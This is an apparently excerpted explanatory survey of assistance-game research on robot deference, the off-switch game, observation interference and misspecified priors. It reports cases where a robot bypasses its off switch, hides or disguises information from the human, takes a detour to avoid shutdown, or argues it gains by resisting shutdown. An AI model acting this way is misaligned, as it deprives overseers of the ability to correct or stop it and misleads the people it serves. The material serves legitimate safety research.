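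The example also relies on the robot having the wrong prior. Six of the nine actions came from people with goal B, but the robot starts with even odds, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of two to one in favour of B, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 only 16/125 (0.128). The general point still holds with a correct prior, because one imperfect model may be more accurate about common actions while another is more accurate about the differences between goals. It applies to any human model that engineers fit to data and judge by its predictions.

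### Steering a robot in one step

Seven years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defended the pedagogic robot on different grounds, arguing that it gives the human more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate.

In one example, two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one more, and then the robot does. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

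A literal human who wants the wide shape puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she chooses at random between the side and the top, since either works. A literal robot that sees a block at the side therefore raises its probability of the wide shape from b to 2b / (1 + b). If b was 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top instead, she would have ruled out the wide shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot thinks she is.

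A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape puts her block on top, because this removes all doubt. A block at the side can then signal the wide shape. A pedagogic robot that understands this builds the right shape every time, as long as it initially gave both shapes some chance. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in any game where each goal has its own signals and the human can use them without losing reward. Their algorithm checks whether a game has this property and finds the signals about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal.

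The office-supplies game does not qualify. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and at θ = 0.49 the human gives up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot corrigible, a word that AI safety researchers usually apply to systems that let people correct them or shut them down. They use it to mean that the human can convey any of the candidate goals to the robot and have it carried out. They assume that the human knows her goal and the robot's initial belief, is perfectly rational, and works out the same signals as the robot.

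If b is below 1/3 and the literal robot never errs, a human who wants the wide shape gets 0 whichever position she chooses, so she has no reason to prefer the side. The method solves this by having her imagine a literal robot that sometimes errs, which gives the side an advantage. If b is 0.2 and the imagined robot has a noise level of 0.2, that advantage is only about 0.07 points, and a human with the same noise level would choose the side, the right signal, 59 per cent of the time. If she imagines a robot with a noise level of 1 instead, she chooses it 99 per cent of the time.

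The game's payoffs also show what happens if the human is literal. With b at 0.2 and no random errors, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.2 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan proved this ranking. A literal human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then confidently builds the wrong shape. On average, its belief in her true goal falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while a literal robot's rises to about 0.83.

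Both papers are right about this game. The pedagogic robot lets a person who knows the signals get either shape, which the literal robot can't do. But it does better on average only if more than half of its users know the signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation, so their results don't show how many people would know them.

### Agreeing on what the signals mean

Teaching also depends on both players reading the signals the same way, as with the bell codes for tea and coffee. Fisac and colleagues point out that people often settle on the most obvious convention, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, and suggest that robots should do the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the behaviour of a literal human as the focal point, so both players start from the same place and arrive at the same code.

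*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that mismatched codes are also a danger in the bandit game, where the human is still learning what she likes. If she uses her choices purely as messages to the robot, the pair can learn as well as possible, but they may do arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets those messages using a different code.

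Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether two players can develop a code through repeated play. In their game, the robot never sees θ, but it does see the reward after each round. This makes the problem easier than the original assistance game, where the robot can learn only from the human's behaviour. The human's algorithm plans for both players, while the robot tries responses to each of her actions and keeps track of which work.

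Their guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent of the best possible reward, comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. Suppose the human can ring a bell once, twice or three times, and the robot can bring any of twenty trays, each of which suits her in some moods. The best code assigns the three signals to the three trays that together suit the most moods. Choosing those trays is a standard computer science problem called maximum coverage. A simple approach is to keep adding the tray that suits the most moods not yet covered. With k signals, each new tray closes at least 1/k of the gap between the number of moods covered so far and the best possible number. After k trays, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible number, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as k grows.

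Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate algorithm that works even when the human's actions have value of their own, but it relies on the same diminishing returns. Maximum coverage is a special case of their game, so a known hardness result for maximum coverage limits what any efficient algorithm can guarantee, though particular games may still be easy to solve exactly.

The shortfall from this 63 per cent benchmark, called regret, has two sources. The planner takes time to find a good pair of policies, and the robot takes time to catch up whenever the planner changes policy. Over T rounds, the planner changes policy about √T times. A robot following a target that changes p times has a regret of about √(Tp), so with p = √T the total grows as T^(3/4). If the players share a code from the start, the human can announce each new policy so the robot doesn't have to rediscover it, and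 regret grows as about √T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds without the shared code and 4 times as many with it.

These guarantees allow θ to change between rounds, but only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each goal after seeing the earlier rounds, no algorithm could bring the average regret to zero. With three goals and two human actions, the players could lose at least a sixth of a point per round, out of a maximum of 1. The guarantees therefore do not cover a person whose goals change in response to the robot's behaviour, such as the man whom a robot turns into a conspiracy theorist.

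The human has to run a planning algorithm in every round, so this model is more plausible for two machines learning to work together than for a person with a new assistant.

### Teaching and the off switch

None of these results is about deference. The proof that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, the cooking simulations and the regret guarantees all concern payoff. Milli and Dragan's theorem also ranks payoffs, and their experiment measures how accurately the robot infers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac come closest to studying deference, but their corrigible robot follows the human's signals about which goal to pursue, and their game has no off switch.

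The original off-switch theorem does not depend on whether the human teaches the robot, because it covers a single round, in which she has nothing to gain from teaching. In a longer game, she might stop a slightly useful action to teach the robot something, but if both players follow an optimal pair of policies, she would do so only when the lesson was worth more than the action.

The danger is that a robot may treat the human's behaviour as teaching when it isn't. In the earlier example, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth −20. The robot describes the plan, and the human says nothing. If the robot thinks she is a teacher who would object to a bad plan ten times out of eleven, and never to a good one, her silence raises its confidence in the plan to 99 per cent. It will then wait at the off switch only if she is right at least 98 per cent of the time.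 But if she is a literal human who never volunteers objections, her silence is not evidence about the plan. The robot's confidence should have stayed at 90 per cent, and it should have waited for her if she was right at least 82 per cent of the time.

The learning property holds if the robot knows whether the human is teaching. It fails when a pedagogic robot is paired with a literal human, as in the block example. The opposite mistake did less harm in that example, because a literal robot still moved towards a teacher's true goal, though more slowly than it could have.

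Teaching complicates the shared-interest property but does not clearly violate it. When θ is 0.49 and the human makes one paperclip and one staple, a literal robot becomes certain that θ is exactly 0.5. The human has given it a false belief, but 0.5 is much closer to the truth than the 0.25 it would have inferred from two staples, and both players gain. None of the papers tests whether a robot could gain by misleading the human.

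## Humans who know less than the robot

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the robot's action is worth. In practice, the robot may have read files she has not opened or run tests whose results she has not seen, so her decision to stop it is partly a guess. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that such a robot can do better by bypassing the switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and the two share a goal.

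### The file deletion game

In this version of the off-switch game, the state of the world is random, and the human and the robot each make a private observation of it. The robot's three options and the shared payoff are the same as before. If the robot waits, the human decides using her own observation and whatever she can infer from the robot's choice to wait. Both players know the rules and the probabilities, and there is no penalty for waiting.

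In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code that works properly on only one of them, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
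| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human presses the switch. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The robot's best policy is to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the two could pool their information, they would average 2.

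With legacy code, the human would give the wrong answer for either version, because she reasons perfectly but about the wrong mixture of possibilities. She would block code worth +3 and approve code worth −1. Waiting is therefore worth −0.5 to the robot and acting at once is worth 1, so the deference incentive Δ is −1.5.

In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, an earlier version of the same paper, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove two results about who should decide. If the robot's observation adds nothing to what the human's reveals about the state, the robot can always wait for the human's decision without loss. This result covers the original off-switch game and holds even if the human does not know the full state. If the human's observation adds nothing to the robot's, the robot can do equally well by never waiting. The second result is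 uncomfortable because people worry most about shutting down AI systems that know far more than they do.

The robot bypasses the switch only when this raises the human's expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. A robot that maximizes it could then avoid shutdown when she would, all things considered, want it to stop.

### When more information means less waiting

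Giving the human more information seems an obvious remedy. It never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but it can make the robot wait less. In a variant of the file game there are three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The code is worth −0.75 on average in those cases, so she refuses on both and agrees on 2.0. The robot does best by always waiting, for an average payoff of 1.

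If she sees the full number, she also lets the code run on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. Her decisions about code B are now always right, but those about code A are worse, because she allows the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and still blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The robot therefore runs code A without asking and waits for her decision only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the robot always waited.

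Giving the robot less information can backfire too. Garber and colleagues describe a robot that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Only she knows which she is, and only the robot sees how many bugs there are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A robot that can tell whether there are few, some, or many bugs acts at once if there are many and waits otherwise. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", acting at once in those two cases is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 1.75. So it waits only when there are few bugs, which means the less informed robot defers less.

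### Messages between the human and the robot

Enough communication solves the problem. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, with no penalty for communicating, it can always wait without lowering the payoff. In the file game, a single message, "legacy" or "modern", is enough to raise the payoff to 2. If the human can tell the robot everything instead, the robot never needs to wait.

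A limited channel can reduce deference. Suppose the robot has one of three programs, the human has one of four computers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs below adapt an example by Garber and colleagues:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Computer 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

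The robot's best policy depends on how many different messages it can send:

- With no messages, it always waits. The human agrees only on computer 4, and the average payoff is 2.5.
- With two messages, it announces program 1 or program 2 and waits, but runs program 3 without asking. The average payoff is about 3.29.
- With three messages, it announces every program and always waits. The average payoff is about 3.46.

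With two messages, the robot could still always wait if it also used one of them for program 3. The human would then confuse program 3 with another program, and the payoff would be 3.25. The original example has the equivalent of +1 where this table has +1.5, so the two policies tie there. With +1.5, waiting less is the only optimal policy. If program 3 becomes more common and the payoffs are rescaled to match, the probability that the robot waits can be made arbitrarily small.

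Garber and colleagues also show that a robot may wait less when the human can no longer send it messages. In their example this is less worrying, because the robot switches itself off instead of waiting, and never acts without permission.

So far, the human has drawn conclusions from the robot's decision to ask her. In the file game, for example, she can infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't make such inferences. They think this human is more realistic, because experiments show that people playing games tend to reason only one or two steps ahead.

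Giving this human more information can leave her worse off. Suppose an action is worth +1 in one situation, −4 in another, and either +2 or −3 in a third, depending on something only the robot sees. If she can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the first, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she can recognize only the situation worth −4, she allows the action in the other two. The robot then asks her only when it sees that the third situation would be worth +2, and otherwise switches itself off. This raises the average payoff to 1/2, so the robot has a reason to keep her less informed.

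### Three reasons to hide information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied this incentive in assistance games generally. They say a robot interferes with the human's observations if it takes one action when another would have the same effect on the world and give her strictly more information. One observation gives her more information than another if she could produce the second by adding noise to the first.

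A robot without private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose a robot tries to install software, succeeding half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log showing the result, she would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run the experiment. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The robot therefore switches the log on, although this exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward a system for hiding error messages.

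When the robot has private information, it may hide something to convey something more useful. In one example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, and installs one of them. The robot knows which versions are compatible with her other software but cannot tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If the list had four versions and only one was compatible, this would raise her chance of choosing correctly from 25 per cent to 100 per cent.

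A robot may also hide information to find out what the human wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Later, the robot will have to choose between these types for her. If both computers use ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The robot therefore makes one look like a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, and at worst she gets her less preferred brand for one job.

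The third reason is to make a decision easier for a human who makes random errors. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human with a noise level of 1 must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better.

With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, so she chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses it 73.1 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, and gets 3.86 on average. So the robot gives her the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that a game like this exists for every noise level above zero. The result depends on the human being careless when little is at stake, and they did not test it on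 real people.

The remedies differ:

| Reason for hiding information | If the human plays optimally | If she can state her preferences | If the robot can tell her what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass on what the robot knows | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| To learn her preferences | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| To prevent random errors | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

An optimal human could reveal her preferences through a code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips" regardless of what she thinks of the two on offer. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, and it would be simpler for her to tell the robot her preference. Messages do not help with the random errors in the example about settings, because neither the human nor the robot has private information to share.

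If the human and the robot can send each other any message without spending time or effort, at least one optimal pair of policies needs no hidden observations or strange codes. Emmons and colleagues still expect robots to have reasons to interfere with observations in practice, because communication takes people time and effort and they may misunderstand what a robot tells them.

In one simulation, a human chose among five products. The value of each product was the sum of two random numbers, one visible to the human and the other sometimes visible to the robot. The robot could steer her away from a product by hiding her number for it, but this destroyed information that only she had. When she chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her. When she was more rational, hiding too many lowered the payoff. The robot gained nothing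 by hiding products when it saw none of its own numbers, and its incentive to hide them grew as it saw more.

### Why information still has value

In the CUDA example, the human does better with a shorter list. If she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can work out from the short list which versions work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem that free information never hurts a person deciding alone by looking at the robot's whole policy, which gives her information even though each single deletion removes some.

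"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy as a whole does not withhold information. If the robot's policy did withhold information, the robot could switch to a more informative one, and the human could add the missing noise herself and behave as before, so the payoff would not change. By this standard, a robot can also withhold information by doing nothing. For example, a robot that knows a door is locked could show the human this by trying the handle in front of her, so not trying it can count as withholding.

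The proof assumes that the human makes the best use of what she sees. In the example about two computers, she just picks the one she likes better, and in the example about settings, she makes random errors. In these cases the robot's whole policy withholds information, and the classic theorem does not apply. The theorem also concerns payoffs, not deference, so it does not rule out that the human in the file game gains from learning more while the robot asks her less often.

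Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy becomes less certain but can still form accurate probabilities. This defence is weaker for a human who doesn't know the policy, because she will believe something false if she takes the disguised computer at face value.

### Carey and Everitt's four conditions

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define a robot as shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what the human knows. This is weaker than obedience, because the robot may ignore a request that she did not need to make. They prove that a CIRL robot is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

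1. The robot can work out the human's preferences from its observations.
2. The robot controls whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The robot knows everything the human has observed, apart from her preferences themselves.

The fourth condition fails in the file game, because the robot cannot see the version number. The third fails as well, since a human with version 1.0 would refuse legacy code that would work.

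These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the robot in the file game is shutdown aligned without meeting them. Under its best policy, the human's expected payoff is 1.5 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she has no reason on either version to want the robot off from the start. A shutdown-aligned robot can therefore still bypass the switch.

Carey and Everitt consider shutdown alignment a poor guarantee of control for a related reason. A shutdown-aligned robot serves the human's current values, but may not obey her if she changes her mind. They prefer a stricter standard, under which the robot obeys every shutdown request, makes sure that she requests shutdown whenever it is needed, and never makes shutdown itself harmful. They say that CIRL robots often fail to meet this standard.

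### Writing deference into the objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the robot's objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty about what the human wants. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. waiting for the human, which scores +1, while acting at once or switching itself off scores −1;
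2. keeping the off switch working;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding side effects that close off future options;
5. doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to wait. In the file game, task payoffs range from −5 to +5, so bypassing the human could gain at most 10. Bypassing her also lowers the first score by 2, so a weight above 5 on that score would outweigh the gain if these were the only two scores. Nayebi's conditions require a larger weight, to cover the other scores too.

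This robot always waits in the one-round game, no matter what each side knows or how often the human makes mistakes. It waits even if it is certain of the right answer.

In the file game, the effect of always waiting depends on whether the robot can explain itself. If it can't, always waiting lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's robot can send messages, and if it says which code it has, the payoff rises to 2. The truthfulness score penalizes false statements but not silence, so the robot's reason to volunteer this information comes from the task score.

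A larger drawback is that the outcome now depends on the human's judgement. For example, a self-driving car built this way would wait for permission even from a toddler. Nayebi proves that a robot can meet the standard for deference and still do harm on average. To guarantee that the human does not lose on average, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the off switch whenever her information favours it and that shutting down is not itself harmful. The human also has to be available, because the robot asks about every action.

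Developers would also have to train systems to estimate the five scores. In the one-round game, the chance that the robot acts without permission, lies or causes a lasting side effect grows at most in proportion to the errors in these estimates and in the robot's planning.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only a robot that values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem requires a safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that total, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Even then, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round. Nayebi lists other practical limits, such as the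 need to set the weights by hand, but not the limit on γ.

Finally, the robot and the human no longer have the same payoff. The human may want a job done without interruptions, but the robot is rewarded for asking her questions.

### Deference and shared interest

The deference property holds if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, or if the robot can tell her all of it without penalty. If neither condition holds, the property can fail, as the file game shows. Nayebi's robot defers even then, but only because it gets an extra reward for deferring.

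The shared-interest property holds for whole policies if the human plays optimally. The robot may still hide single facts, but it never needs to leave her with less information overall. If she makes random errors, or chooses what she likes without trying to inform the robot, it can increase their shared payoff by hiding or disguising what she sees. None of these papers tests the learning property directly, although the disguised computer example shows that a robot may mislead someone to learn about her.

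Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original off-switch paper, also co-wrote the papers on the file game and on observation interference. Both papers report their unfavorable results in their abstracts. Garber and colleagues warn that simple attempts to make a robot defer may backfire, and leave open how often examples like theirs arise in real life. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could tell users when they are withholding information and let users override that choice.

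## Robots that are wrong about what the human could want

A robot in an assistance game considers only the goals its designers included. If the true goal is not one of them, nothing the human does can raise its probability above zero. Filan (2021) said in an AXRP interview with Hadfield-Menell that a robot can recover from a prior that is wrong by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true goal. Hadfield-Menell replied that in practice the problem is missing features, meaning things that matter to people but that the system does not measure. For example, Facebook's software measured how much people used the site but not how much they regretted using it.

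### Orders that the robot may refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in a game of repeated orders. In each round the robot has a new set of actions. The human orders one of them, and the robot then does whatever it thinks best. An action's reward is θ·φ, the sum of its features φ weighted by the goal θ. Only the human knows the weights, and she makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

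The paper tracks two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot expects to earn compared with following every order, so a blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if the robot's posterior belief is correct, the best robot's autonomy advantage is never negative. This robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, which is the action's features multiplied by the average weights given all the orders so far. Since the human's order is one of the available actions, the robot's choice is at least as good on average as following the order.

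The best robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it learns her preference weights and eventually obeys only when her order is the right one. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot gains in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

### Missing and superfluous features

Suppose a robot books train tickets and knows only about price and journey time. One train costs $10 and takes one hour, another costs $20 and takes two, and a third costs $30 and takes three. The customer orders the $20 ticket because only that train has a wheelchair space. Whatever weights the robot gives to price and time, it values this train halfway between the other two, so this train can never be the best of the three. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and books a different train, even if this is her first order.

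Milli and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with ten random actions per round, ten features that mattered to the human and a noise level of 2. Their robot acted on the weights that made the human's orders so far most likely, so it followed her first order if any weights it considered would justify that order.

A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct features. It still earned more reward than a robot that followed every order, and its advantage over that robot eventually reached the maximum possible. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could earn less reward than if it had followed every order.

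Geometry helps to explain the difference. If a robot choosing among ten random actions knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can look best, so it refuses a first order for any of the other eight. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is the best under some set of weights. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

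### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. With the right features, they nearly always would. If they would lead to a different action for more than a small fraction of the orders, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

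In the simulations, a robot with a trial period of ten orders earned more than an unchecked robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were missing. But the check considers each order separately, so it can miss a serious omission. A robot that knows nine of the ten features can find weights to justify any single order, so it always passes, even if the tenth feature is the one the human cares about most.

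Carey describes a robot that passes the check while making a worse mistake. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot predicts every order perfectly, yet after the trial period it does the wrong thing in every round, so the total loss grows without limit. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

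### One wrong sign

In Carey's main examples, programmers make an error in the reward function. A robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 0.1 probability that the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus, and the robot does not know that this could happen.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
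| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so it ignores orders to follow the safe one. The error does harm only when θ is 1, which is half the time. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which contributes −2.5 to her average payoff. No outcome gives her more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of games cannot make up for this. Even if everything else goes perfectly, her average is −1.05.

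Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot has begun the risky plan but before any harm occurs. The result does not change. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot believes that going on is worth either 2 or 54, so it can explain a shutdown order only as a random order given by mistake. It believes that the human gives random orders less than 1 per cent of the time.

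If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down when told to, the human can order the safe plan, then order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky plan anyway. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She could raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the risky plan whenever θ is 0.

This protection disappears if the robot can reach the risky plan by another route that avoids the switch. The faulty robot knows that the human might shut it down, if only by accident, so it takes the detour and the average loss of 2.5 returns. Carey tries two remedies:

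- Paying the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down makes it willing to stop, but a sound robot then shuts itself down too. The human gets 0 every time.
- Paying the robot whatever it would have expected from continuing removes its reason to resist the switch, but not always its reason to avoid it. Carey shows that if the detour costs the robot 0.01, it stays on the ordinary route and the human can stop it. If the detour earns it 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts, it takes the detour.

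Carey chose these numbers to make the game a losing one. If the risky plan could lose only 20, the average without a switch would be 0.45, and the game would be worth playing. But the faulty robot would still ignore its off switch, whatever the size of the loss.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not rely on the rest of the program being correct. He recommends a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the robot's actions. Even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong, the robot should have no reason to remove or ignore the module and some small reason to keep it. Carey thinks it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but does not do so. Removing the robot's reasons to avoid the switch is much harder than forcing it to obey.

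### A dispute about fragility

The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the off-switch result can fail even without programming errors. It relaxes three assumptions of the original game: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty.

In one of the post's examples, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for a moment and then propose the other action. As a remedy, the post suggests letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational human would then order a shutdown only if neither action was worth taking.

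Longer games also require the human to judge longer plans, which she is more likely to misjudge. She could instead approve one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. If questions take up her time, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

The post finds these failures fairly mild. The robot tends to pause or wait for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human just rejected. The post therefore suggests treating corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, as a matter of degree, and studying how much is enough to avoid catastrophe.

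Carey's faulty robot fails more severely, because it carries out exactly the plan that the human rejected. One commenter similarly argues that the post should have concentrated on errors in the robot's model, because even an irrational human causes few problems if the robot knows exactly how she errs and its prior includes her true values. The same commenter doubts that approving small steps is safe, because a person could approve every bit that an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message would do.

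The commenter also says that an assistance game provides only "object-level corrigibility". The user can correct the robot's beliefs about the goal, but not the rules by which the robot forms those beliefs, which in Carey's game include the wrong sign.

A reply in defence of the post notes that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. It also says that an assistant that asks only when it is unsure is more useful than one that always asks, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. But the reply concedes Carey's point with an example about ice cream. If a robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla, her request for chocolate will not change that belief, because the robot may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes.

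### How wide a prior can be

Defenders of assistance games answer that a robot should never be so certain. Stuart Russell argues that a robot could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

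A wider prior can help a lot in Carey's own game. Suppose the faulty robot allows a 10 per cent chance that its sign is wrong, and thinks that the human gives the wrong order 1 per cent of the time. Before she gives an order, the robot puts the probability that the risky plan is harmful at 5 per cent. A shutdown order raises it to about 84 per cent. The robot then expects to lose about 38 by continuing, so it shuts down.

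This robot is safe because someone anticipated that particular error. Carey replies that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason exactly about all possible worlds and values. Even 30 yes-or-no features allow about a billion goals. Designers will therefore use approximations, which may have their own bugs and would still have to let the robot learn what matters in every future situation.

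The human also has to give more information when the robot's prior is wide. If the robot starts with a billion equally likely goals, she needs to give at least 30 yes-or-no answers to identify hers, because each answer can rule out at most half of those that remain. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot with a much larger set of possible goals should begin with a long period of general deference, because it needs more information before it can be useful. He thought a robot could weigh orders against its own judgement where designers had identified the relevant features well, as they perhaps have for self-driving cars. He also said that the methods available in 2021 could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need.

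Hadfield-Menell described a partial solution called inverse reward design, in which the robot treats its programmed reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. In his example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass and then sends it to Hawaii, where it finds lava. The tests included no lava, so the robot infers that the designer never thought about it and remains unsure whether lava is good or bad. It may still drive across if it maximizes expected reward, so it also has to plan cautiously, and the designers have to specify what it should fall back on when it is unsure. The method depends on the robot noticing that lava is new, so it would not help a robot whose sensors classified lava as dirt, which is the kind of error in Carey's example of the two actions.

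Russell also argues that a small error in the prior need not matter. If the prior excludes the true goal but includes one so close that pursuing it gives people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than on their own. This is right, but it measures the size of an error by its effect on the benefit. A small mistake in the program can have a large effect. In Carey's game, one wrong sign makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54.

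Yudkowsky objects that an AI that is uncertain about what people want can still have reason to resist shutdown. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know which colour. The AI wants to learn from people, but it gains nothing by letting them switch it off. It does better to resist, find out the colour and then make the paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that an AI will stop listening once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

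Russell replies that the robot would still ask permission before doing anything that might be harmful, and that continued observation is no problem if it is guaranteed to be harmless. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's examples show that this can happen when the designers make a mistake. They do not show how likely it is with a carefully chosen prior, and neither side offers evidence about that.

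### Deference and learning

A robot loses its incentive to defer to the human when its prior excludes the true goal. The off-switch theorem still holds, but it does not ensure deference here, because Carey's faulty robot is certain that the risky plan is good. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and expects to lose by waiting for anyone else.

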